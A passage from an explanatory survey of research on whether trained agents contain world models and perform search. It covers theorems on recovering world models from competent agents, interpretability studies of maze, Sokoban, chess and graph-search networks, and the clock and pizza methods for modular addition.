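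An optimal agent chooses the more likely goal, so with the sticky door it prefers one success (a 30% chance) to four failures in a row (24%), but prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success. From these two choices alone, a researcher could calculate that the door opens between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time. For agents that don't choose at random, the error with such goals shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

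The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. Such an agent can't find its way to the door, but if it wanders at random, it will eventually push the door as many times as the goal requires. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. The agent needs knowledge only for the first step, when it chooses the more probable result.

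Cifuentes points out that this result depends on how the goals are stated. They refer to the true states of the environment, but they could instead refer only to what the agent observes. In that case, if every state looked the same, an optimal agent would need no world model. The goals also have no deadline, so an agent loses nothing by wandering. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if taking longer put the agent at a disadvantage.

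### Good performance on average

An evaluator can usually measure an agent's average performance but can't guarantee its performance on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore proves similar results from average *regret*, measured here as the fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. It also cites two other 2026 papers that recover world models in fully observed environments: *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, and *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs*, by Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues.

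Nayebi treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better side wins with probability 0.5 + *m* and the agent picks the worse side a fraction *w* of the time, its regret is *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*). If the better side wins 75% of the time, an agent that picks the worse side in one bet out of ten has a regret of about 0.067. If the better side wins only 51% of the time, even an agent that always picks the worse side has a regret of about 0.039. Low average regret therefore limits the agent's mistakes on clear bets but allows many mistakes on close ones.

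When the agent can see the state, low average regret on bets like those about the door again lets us recover an approximate model. But the bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals are. For example, an agent with an average regret of 1% could be completely wrong about one transition in a hundred.

The recovered model doesn't include every kind of causal knowledge. Imagine two machines, each with two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin. In one machine, the lamp lights on heads whichever button someone presses. In the other, the left button lights it on heads and the right button on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time, so an agent that knows every transition probability still can't distinguish the machines. If it presses the left button and the lamp lights, it can't tell whether the right button would have lit it too. Nayebi uses a pair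 of models like this to show that even optimal performance on the test goals doesn't require an agent to know what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### The same bets from different predictions

When the agent can't see the state, Nayebi defines goals in terms of future observations instead of states, so that an agent can't achieve a goal without noticing. Each bet is on whether a certain event will happen if the agent takes a certain series of actions. When one side of a bet is clearly more likely to win, an agent with low average regret must usually be able to tell which side it is.

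But even an agent that always bets optimally may not reveal its predictions. Suppose a hidden coin decides at the start whether an agent will see only green lights or only red ones, and nothing the agent does can change this. The chance of green is 60% in one environment and 90% in another. Because green is more likely in both, the best answer to any bet is yes if a run of green lights would win it and no otherwise. An optimal agent therefore bets the same way in both environments, even though the correct predictions differ.

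Nayebi shows that a researcher can recover the agent's predictions by offering it a choice between each bet and a lottery with known odds. In the first environment but not the second, an optimal agent would prefer a lottery with a 70% chance of winning to a bet on green. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced from 5% to 95%, and an agent with no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 1%, the typical error can be as large as 0.15.

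### What an agent has to remember

Wrong bets can also show that an agent has forgotten something. Suppose a rat sees a light at the entrance to a maze, on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and then walks to a junction that always looks the same. The food is on the same side as the light 90% of the time. If the rat has forgotten where the light was, it can't be right more than half the time on average. The best possible rate is 90%, so its average regret, measured as the shortfall divided by the best possible rate, is at least 0.44.

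Nayebi proves a general version of this. If two histories clearly call for opposite bets but leave the agent's memory the same, the agent must have regret. An agent with low enough regret must therefore remember the difference between the histories. The theorem doesn't specify how the agent stores that difference.

If the tests fall into several groups, the memory has to keep the distinctions that matter in each group. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". It doesn't imply that the agent has a separate part for each group, because a single undivided memory could hold all the distinctions.

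A stronger result holds for agents with *minimal* memories, which contain only the distinctions needed for clear bets. As two such agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests, their memories must match except for how the states are labelled. One rat might remember "the light was on the left" and another "don't go right", but each memory state in one rat corresponds to exactly one in the other. Similarly, the smallest automaton for a given behaviour is unique except for the names of its states.

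Real agents may remember much more than they need, in which case their memories don't have to match. Even agents with matching memories may use them differently. For example, one rat might turn left in a maze out of habit, while another imagines both arms and compares them.

### Containing a world model and using it

The procedure that Richens and colleagues describe needs only the agent's policy, so it recovers the same world model from any two agents with the same policy. One agent might search an explicit map, while the other uses a lookup table with an action for every combination of history and goal. The theorem applies equally to both, because its premises concern only how often the agent succeeds.

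The table contains a world model in the sense that someone could work out the transition probabilities from it. Similarly, one can calculate a place's latitude from a table of its sunrise times, but nobody has to do so to find out when the sun will rise tomorrow. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues use the same recovery procedure for every agent and environment, and its only source of information about the environment is the agent's choices. If the recovered probabilities are right, the information must have come from the agent. This differs from the flexible translations that found an algorithm in networks with random weights, where the translation itself supplied the algorithm.

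Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a lookup table for a complex environment would be far too large to build, so a realistic agent has to represent how things affect each other, for instance that rain makes walking less attractive. But such a representation doesn't have to involve planning.

A very simple agent can pursue the goals in the proof optimally without predicting outcomes or comparing plans. For example, it could store the number three for the sticky door and, for every cell, the direction that leads back to N. When it receives an either-or goal about ten attempts at the door, it steps east if *k* is at least three and west otherwise. It then repeatedly follows the stored directions to N and pushes the door. This agent still contains the relevant part of a world model almost explicitly, since the stored number divided by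 ten is the probability that the door will open.

The theorem's premises require competence at every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a few of those goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that could handle them all would have to compute its answers. None of these theorems proves that it would have to compute them by planning. They establish at most the world model, one of the three parts of Altair's hypothesised agent structure.

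Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Rodney Brooks's case against world models. They conclude that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long-term goals must learn a world model. The theorem supports this if "world model" means recoverable information. But a robot without a central model or planner could satisfy the theorem if its layers of simple behaviours encoded the right information. The theorem doesn't cover Brooks's robots because they had a few built-in aims and couldn't accept new goals.

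### Applying the theorem to an unfamiliar agent

To apply the theorem, an observer first has to know that the agent is competent. The agent's failure rate is measured against the best possible success rate, which the observer generally can't calculate without already knowing the environment's transition probabilities. In that case, the recovered model provides no new information about the environment, although it may show which parts of the environment the agent has learned.

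Alternatively, the observer could assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure then recovers those beliefs, even if they are false. This could help explain why an agent makes mistakes. But the assumption already presupposes that the agent has a world model, so the result can't be evidence that it has one.

An agent may also have a world model without satisfying the theorem's premises. It might know exactly how its environment works but plan so badly that it fails at many goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could then miss some of what the agent knows, though a probe of its activations might find it.

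The theorem doesn't apply to the wall follower or the searcher from the nine-cell maze, because neither satisfies its premises. Both have one fixed goal, so nobody can tell them to go to SE and then back to W, or ask them the either-or questions. The searcher, the only one of the three agents that actually searches, also enters the maze without a map. Even if someone gave it either-or goals, it would have to commit itself on its first step, before it could find out whether going south from N leads to C. Whenever it guessed wrong, it would have no chance of success, which means a failure rate of 1.

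An agent that satisfies the premises in this maze must be able to pursue a wide range of goals and must know the maze before it starts. One such agent could store a map and search it each time it receives a goal. Another could store answers worked out beforehand, at least for the 324 questions that reveal the map. If both made the same choices, the researcher would recover the same correct map from each but would not know which one had searched.

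## Search and heuristics found inside trained networks

Good performance alone can't show whether an agent searches, so researchers have examined the internals of trained networks. Most of these networks solve mazes or puzzles, where it is fairly clear what a search would have to do and researchers can check a suspected plan against the agent's next moves.

### The mouse that sometimes ignored the cheese

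Besides the CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the mazes had no loops. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and has no memory, so it chooses each move using only the current picture.

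When the cheese was away from the top-right corner, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and occasionally to neither. This behaviour alone is evidence against the simplest kind of planner, one that values both places and weighs each against the number of steps needed to reach it. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse came to a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether it would do so 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the outcome after the researchers had accounted for the length of the path. That distance shouldn't affect a planner that counts steps, because the mouse can't walk through walls.

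An earlier post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that the mouse went four squares out of its way for the cheese in one maze but didn't go two squares out of its way in another, where the cheese was farther from the top right.

Before any results were out, Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who supervised the project, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to guess how the network worked. One reader pointed out that following the right-hand wall would solve every training maze, but thought a network this large could learn something better, such as joining small patches of the maze into larger ones while keeping track of which openings connect. Another expected something like diffusion, in which signals spread along the passages from the cheese and the mouse, combined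 with a rule of thumb for heading to the top right. Any of these mechanisms could have solved the training mazes. The wall follower is the least plausible, because the network has no memory of which way the mouse is facing and would have to infer it from the picture.

Mini and colleagues examined 128 *channels* about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, the positive activations moved with the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, but also some other information. Turner and colleagues had found a smaller difference using another measure, the average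 change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves, which was 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place and 0.88% when it was in the same place.

When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network to a large positive value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The method worked best for places near the route to the top right. Changing all 11 channels together worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

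Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. A commenter on the earlier post asked why the channels didn't simply represent a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that depends on where the cheese is, and that any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that don't look like motivation. This is reasonable, but another of the team's experiments fits the commenter's reading quite well. The researchers recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and called this change the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted it from the activations, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. The same vector worked in other mazes if the cheese was in the same place, as if subtracting it hid the cheese at that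 spot. Adding the vector had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese.

Inspection therefore confirmed that the cheese's position influences the mouse through identifiable activations, but did not reveal how the network turns that position into a route. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand in any depth how the rest of the network used the channels.

### Maps in maze-solving transformers

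Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists the pairs of connected neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target. The network must write the path one cell at a time. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path. The two networks that the researchers chose to examine solved 96.6% and 94.3% of the mazes.

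Unlike the wall follower, these networks can't back out of a dead end, so they have to output the correct cell at every fork. This suggests that they first combine the connections into some kind of map. But the networks trained on Manhattan taxi journeys also gave valid routes, even though their maps were incoherent.

Spies and colleagues found that some attention heads in the first layer copy information to each semicolon from the two cells just before it, so the activations at the semicolon represent the connection between those cells. To isolate these representations, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. One of the transformers had a separate feature for each connection, while the other used two features at a time, one for the particular connection and one that appeared at every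 semicolon.

The researchers then switched individual features on and off. When they switched on the feature for a connection that was not in the maze, the network could write a path that went through the wall. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. One network failed whenever the text listed more connections than its training examples did, yet it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added by switching on its feature. The longer text, rather than the larger number of connections, apparently caused the failures.

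The inference that the networks have an internal map was therefore correct in the sense that they represent the connections and use them. However, the text already lists the connections, and the features are that list in another form. The hard part of solving a maze is chaining the connections into a path, and these experiments don't show whether the networks do this by searching, filling in dead ends or some other method.

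### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from reward without being given a model of the game or a planning algorithm. The network's three main layers consist of channels laid out like the board. The network runs through these layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

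Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist". They listed three abilities a planner should have: coping with new situations, learning from fairly little data and doing better with more time to think. They then tested the network for these abilities rather than looking for a planner inside it. The network did well on all three. It solved 99% of the test levels, while an earlier network with a built-in structure for simulating future moves solved 84%. It also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, put this improvement at 4.7% when the network received the first observation ten times.

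This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The recurrent maze networks also needed more iterations for larger mazes, and the one that Knutson and colleagues studied most closely behaved as if it were filling in dead ends, a method that doesn't compare routes. If a network performs better with extra time, we can infer that it has a calculation to continue, but not what kind of calculation.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To find the plans, they trained a probe to predict from the activations at each square which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. A second probe predicted which direction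 the agent would next step onto the square from. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network first produced a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, although this part of their case rests on examples. They also made the agent wait five steps before moving, and found that the decoded plans predicted its later behaviour more accurately after each pass through the layers.

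To test whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers used levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They changed the activations so that the probes would predict no movement along the short route and a first step along the long one. With this change in the last of the three layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of about the same size had this effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels.

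### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues went further and traced much of the procedure in the weights. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so probes weren't necessary. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will go right. They call these *path channels*, and classified 59 of the network's 96 channels this way.

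1. The first layers detect the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activate the path channels at or next to them. This gives short pieces of path that lead away from the boxes and towards the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, extend each piece by a square at a time. Some extend paths forwards from the boxes and others extend them backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight on are stronger than the kernels for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
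3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the paths from running through them.
4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the same kernels carry the negative values back along it. This erases its last few steps and lets an alternative develop.
5. Where pieces of path conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the others.
6. Other channels pick out the next move at the agent's own square and pass it to the output.

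Suppose a box is on the second square of a row and its target is on the sixth. The box needs a push to the right from squares two, three, four and five. In a simplified version of the procedure, the network first activates the "push right" channel at squares two and five. The kernels then extend the path forwards to three and backwards to four, and the two pieces meet. If there is a wall on square four, the path from the box stops at three. The negative value then spreads back from the wall, and a path that leaves the row can replace the blocked one.

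The kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode how each push changes a box's position. Extra thinking time helps partly because each kernel covers only three by three squares, so a long path takes many rounds to build. In earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network often pauses for a few steps before it acts, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses.

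Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%. When the researchers edited the channels for box movements, the agent took the different move they had chosen 86.3% of the time. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong also allowed a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, which would be hard to explain if the kernels did something else. As the small XOR networks showed, a second explanation may pass the same tests, but it would also have to account for the result on the larger board.

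Guez and colleagues' inference from behaviour was largely correct. The network generates candidate paths and checks them against the targets and obstacles, so it does search. The account is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They did find similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained in the same way.

### Chess without a search program

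Chess programs have traditionally played well by searching through enormous numbers of positions. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million games to predict the ratings that the chess engine Stockfish had given each move by searching. The transformer played without a search program and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. An observer could infer that it recognises good moves by pattern, somewhat as a strong player does at a glance.

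But "without search" describes the program around the network, and a network could still look ahead within its own layers. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in a network from Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, which normally combines its network with search. They studied the network by itself on puzzle positions. Using activation patching, they found that the activations at squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of next move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Diogo Cruz (2025) extended this work and reported that in some positions the network used information about moves up to seven ahead and appeared to consider more than one line of play.

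Bush and colleagues point out that Jenner's team did not investigate whether the network can plan in a wider sense. The network may represent a promising continuation without comparing it with others, although Cruz's results suggest that it does make some comparisons. We also can't infer from these results how Ruoss's transformer works. It had a different design and learned from Stockfish's ratings, so it might look ahead much less or not at all.

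### A language model finds its way through a graph

A *graph* is a set of points with connections between some of them, and finding a route through one usually takes several steps of search. In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) gave a route-finding task to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, to see whether it used one of the standard algorithms.

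Suppose A connects to B and C, B also connects to D, and C also connects to E. A depth-first search from A might visit B, D, C, then E. A *breadth-first search* visits every point one step from the start before any point two steps away, so it would visit B, C, D, then E. If the model ran either algorithm in its layers, we might expect the points to become prominent in that algorithm's order from one layer to the next.

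The possible sequences that Eberle and colleagues extracted from the model's layers did not support either algorithm. As the model processed the prompt, its attention shifted in stages towards the correct path, and its representation of the goal moved gradually, layer by layer, away from that of a competing point. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't seem to form or use an accurate map. It seems to rely on shifts that depend more on its policy than on a step-by-step search.

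These results are evidence against inferring that a network runs a textbook search because it gives correct answers on a task that normally needs one. They don't rule out every kind of search. The Sokoban network, for example, extends many paths at once from both ends, so it wouldn't visit squares in the exact order of either algorithm. The results also concern only what happens inside a single model as it reads a prompt. A language model that writes out its reasoning can work through one route in the text and switch to another when the first fails, which could be a search even if its layers don't perform one.

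### Foragers that seem to know where they are going

Games and mazes have a clear goal, and success usually requires some foresight. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied agents with a looser task. They built a world of 96 by 96 squares in which an agent that sees only its surroundings has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and refill slowly, and an agent that dies starts again in a new world. Except that they also had to keep track of their position relative to the starting point, the agents were standard recurrent networks, with no planner and no training objective that rewarded planning.

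The score measures only how well an agent survives, so the researchers analysed its routes. At first, the agent made loops from its starting point in different directions. Once it had covered most of the world, it travelled more directly between patches it had found. It tended to return to patches it had visited recently or that had yielded a lot of food, so it was not wandering at random. Insects and rodents explore unfamiliar places in a similar way.

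Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning. An agent heading towards food may have planned its route, but it may also be deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic. They therefore trained a decoder on the network's internal state, and the decoder accurately predicted the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They consider this a strong sign of planning.

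Decoding an agent's future position from its state is weaker evidence of planning than the results in Sokoban, because the state can predict the position without containing a plan. In the original nine-cell maze, the agent with the stored list keeps a counter of how many moves it has made. A decoder could use this number to predict every later position perfectly, but the agent never considers where it is going. Similarly, a forager that always went from one patch to the next by habit would be predictable well in advance. A better test would be to change the destination represented in the agent's state. If the agent then took a sensible route to the new destination, that would at least show that it uses the information to steer.

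### Between search and heuristic

The table compares what an observer might infer from each system's behaviour with what researchers found inside.

| System | Inference from behaviour | Found inside | Did the inference hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese network | A planner that weighs fixed goals against distance | Activations that track the cheese and can redirect the mouse | Doubtful even from behaviour; the route-finding is unexplained |
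| Maze transformers | An internal map | Features for single connections, which change the path when altered | Yes for the connections, but the method of finding a path is unknown |
| Sokoban network | Planning | Paths that grow from both ends, with blocked ones pruned | Largely |
| Chess networks | Pattern recognition without look-ahead | In Leela's network, information about later moves that affects the next one | Not for Leela's network |
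| Llama-3.1-8B | A standard search algorithm | A gradual shift towards the correct path | Not for breadth-first or depth-first search |
| Foraging agents | Planned routes, or a good heuristic | Information that predicts positions 50 to 100 steps ahead | Undecided |

We can't use these cases to estimate how often such inferences hold. Researchers chose the Sokoban network because it already behaved like a planner, and the cheese network because it pursued the wrong goal.

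These cases fit poorly into the categories of search and heuristic. The Sokoban network searches, but it never works through its candidates one at a time, and its plan assigns moves to squares rather than laying out a series of future boards. Its preference for straight paths is a heuristic built into the search. In Leela's network, the next move depends on later ones, which is more than a heuristic requires, but there is still little evidence that it compares several continuations. Llama's gradual shift towards the goal doesn't look like a search, but it isn't a simple rule like the wall follower's either.

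The diffusion that one reader proposed for the cheese network shows that search and heuristics can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a signal spreads from the cheese through every open passage, one square at a time, and the mouse always steps to the neighbouring square that the signal reached first. The mouse will take a shortest path in any maze, even one with loops. No part of the network lists or compares paths, and each square responds only to its neighbours. Yet the signal reaches the squares in the same order as a breadth-first search from the cheese, and a programmer who wrote the procedure with a list of squares to visit would call it a breadth-first search.

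## Networks with matching outputs and different internals

Some researchers have compared pairs of trained networks that give the same outputs. They can inspect the internals of both networks, so they don't have to imagine a second mechanism that could produce the same behaviour.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied case is the addition task from the grokking experiments, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task with the numbers 0 to 58. They found that the networks that got every answer right used at least two different methods.

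With twelve numbers instead of 59, the task would be adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face.

The *clock* method adds angles. The number 10 is 300° clockwise from the top and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each point's coordinates, not its angle, so it has to multiply coordinates to add the angles. One coordinate of the result is cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

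The *pizza* method takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, which lies inside the circle. The pairs 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8 also add up to 1 on a clock, and the midpoints of all these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre, from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The method uses an average, and an absolute value because the midpoint can be on either side of the centre. It doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

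The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right. With three circles it got 91.4%.

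The two methods choose the same answers but give them different scores. In the pizza method, the score for the right answer shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre. On the twelve-hour face, the score for 1 is multiplied by 0.97 when the inputs are 12 and 1, by 0.71 when they are 11 and 2, and by 0.26 when they are 10 and 3. In the clock method, the score is the same for all three pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to define a measure that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the score depends only on the gap between the inputs, and 1 if the gap makes no difference. The measure was 0.17 for their example of a pizza network and 0.85 for their example of a clock network. An observer could therefore use the scores to distinguish networks that give the same answers.

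The method a network learned depended largely on its attention heads, which can multiply values together. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of ordinary attention and a fixed version that weights all positions equally. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. The researchers suggest this is because extra width improves the other layers more than it improves attention. Some networks may combine both methods.

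Many networks used neither. By Zhong and colleagues' standard, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later to study in detail.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 both when divided by three and when divided by five.

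The theorem works only for a total with suitable factors, such as 15, and 59 has none. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of neighbouring numbers on that circle. With eleven numbers, for example, one circle could have them in the usual order and another in steps of three: 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. If the first circle narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3, and the second narrows it to 10, 2 or 5, the answer must be 2. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways to find the right part of each circle.

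McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons' input signals with simple combinations of sine waves, as their account requires, without losing accuracy. The number of circles also grew with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, as their theory predicts. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting list as a queue or a linked list.

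Later in 2025, an overlapping team made the stronger claim that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They compared 703 networks and concluded that the supposed clock networks do not use the clock method. If these networks did, the first layer after attention should receive points on the rim of a circle. Instead, the points filled a disc, as they would after averaging. The same was true of a clock network that Zhong's team had published.

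This dispute is partly about facts of the networks, so a more abstract description can't resolve it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have good evidence that the two kinds of network share a disc. But Zhong's example networks differed greatly in how much their scores depended on the gap between the inputs, and the shared disc doesn't by itself explain why.

A high score on this measure rules out the pizza but does not establish the clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the measure to networks that add with 31 numbers, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the cut-off of 0.6 for a pizza. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a third arrangement, shaped like the surface of a ring doughnut, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, and its activity doesn't depend on the gap either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also shows that judging a mechanism by how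 well a formula fits can be misleading. The clock formulas accounted for 81% of the variation in artificial pizza data, and the pizza formulas did equally well on artificial clock data.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as the same mechanism therefore depends on what one compares.

| What one compares | Are the clock and the pizza the same? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes |
| The scores for the right answer | No, only the pizza's depend on the gap between the inputs |
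| The way several circles single out an answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The way the network combines two points on one circle | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; nearly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| The individual weights | No, but two pizza networks have different weights too |

The right level of description depends on the question. McCracken's description explains why a network needs only a handful of circles, whichever method it uses, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing all but one. With only one circle left, Zhong's pizza network failed on every pair of inputs separated by certain gaps, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the gap.

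### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that each draw one picture. A network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's whole behaviour within the frame. Drawing any neuron's activations in the same way shows what that neuron contributes.

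Kumar and colleagues took their main example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Visitors had no set target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, and its picture looks identical to the original.

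The neurons inside the two networks don't match. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and left-right symmetry doesn't appear until the output.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth and changing another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every weight they changed distorted the picture in a way that made no sense as a change to a skull. They call the trained network's internals *fractured*, because it computes the shape of half a face separately in several places when it should do so once, and *entangled*, because changing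 one feature disturbs others. They call the evolved network's internals *unified* and *factored*.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contains orderly features that are each spread over many neurons. They recombined the activations into different variables and changed many weights at once in random directions. The contrast remained, which makes such features less plausible, although the tests could not cover every possible recombination.

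The comparison also favours the evolved network for a reason unrelated to how well it represents a skull. For many generations, Picbreeder mutated weights and visitors kept the results they liked, so lines whose mutants looked bad would have tended to die out. The evolved network therefore descends from networks that had repeatedly passed something like the single-weight test, whereas nothing in the other network's training rewarded it for passing. The two networks do differ internally, but this example doesn't show that networks trained on richer tasks are as disorganised as the other network.

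Nor does it show that gradient descent is to blame. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary program tried to reproduce fixed Picbreeder pictures and ended up with larger networks than the originals, so having a fixed target may matter more than the method. Later work supports some of this caution:

- *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised picture networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.
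- Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to compress the first one's activations, and trained the first to make this easy. A network trained this way drew a butterfly with much more regular internals, and the picture was nearly the same as without the addition.
- *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network mostly gave other skulls, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

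Kumar and colleagues think the difference between the two skull networks matters for learning, because a network in which most changes to the weights destroy the picture should be harder to build on. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares the two kinds of picture network and argues that the unified ones lose less of what they have learned. Sheppard's team found that, with their modification, transformers learned to generalise on a division version of the remainder task in less than a tenth of the usual number of steps. But the modification may have sped up training for some reason other than better internal organisation.

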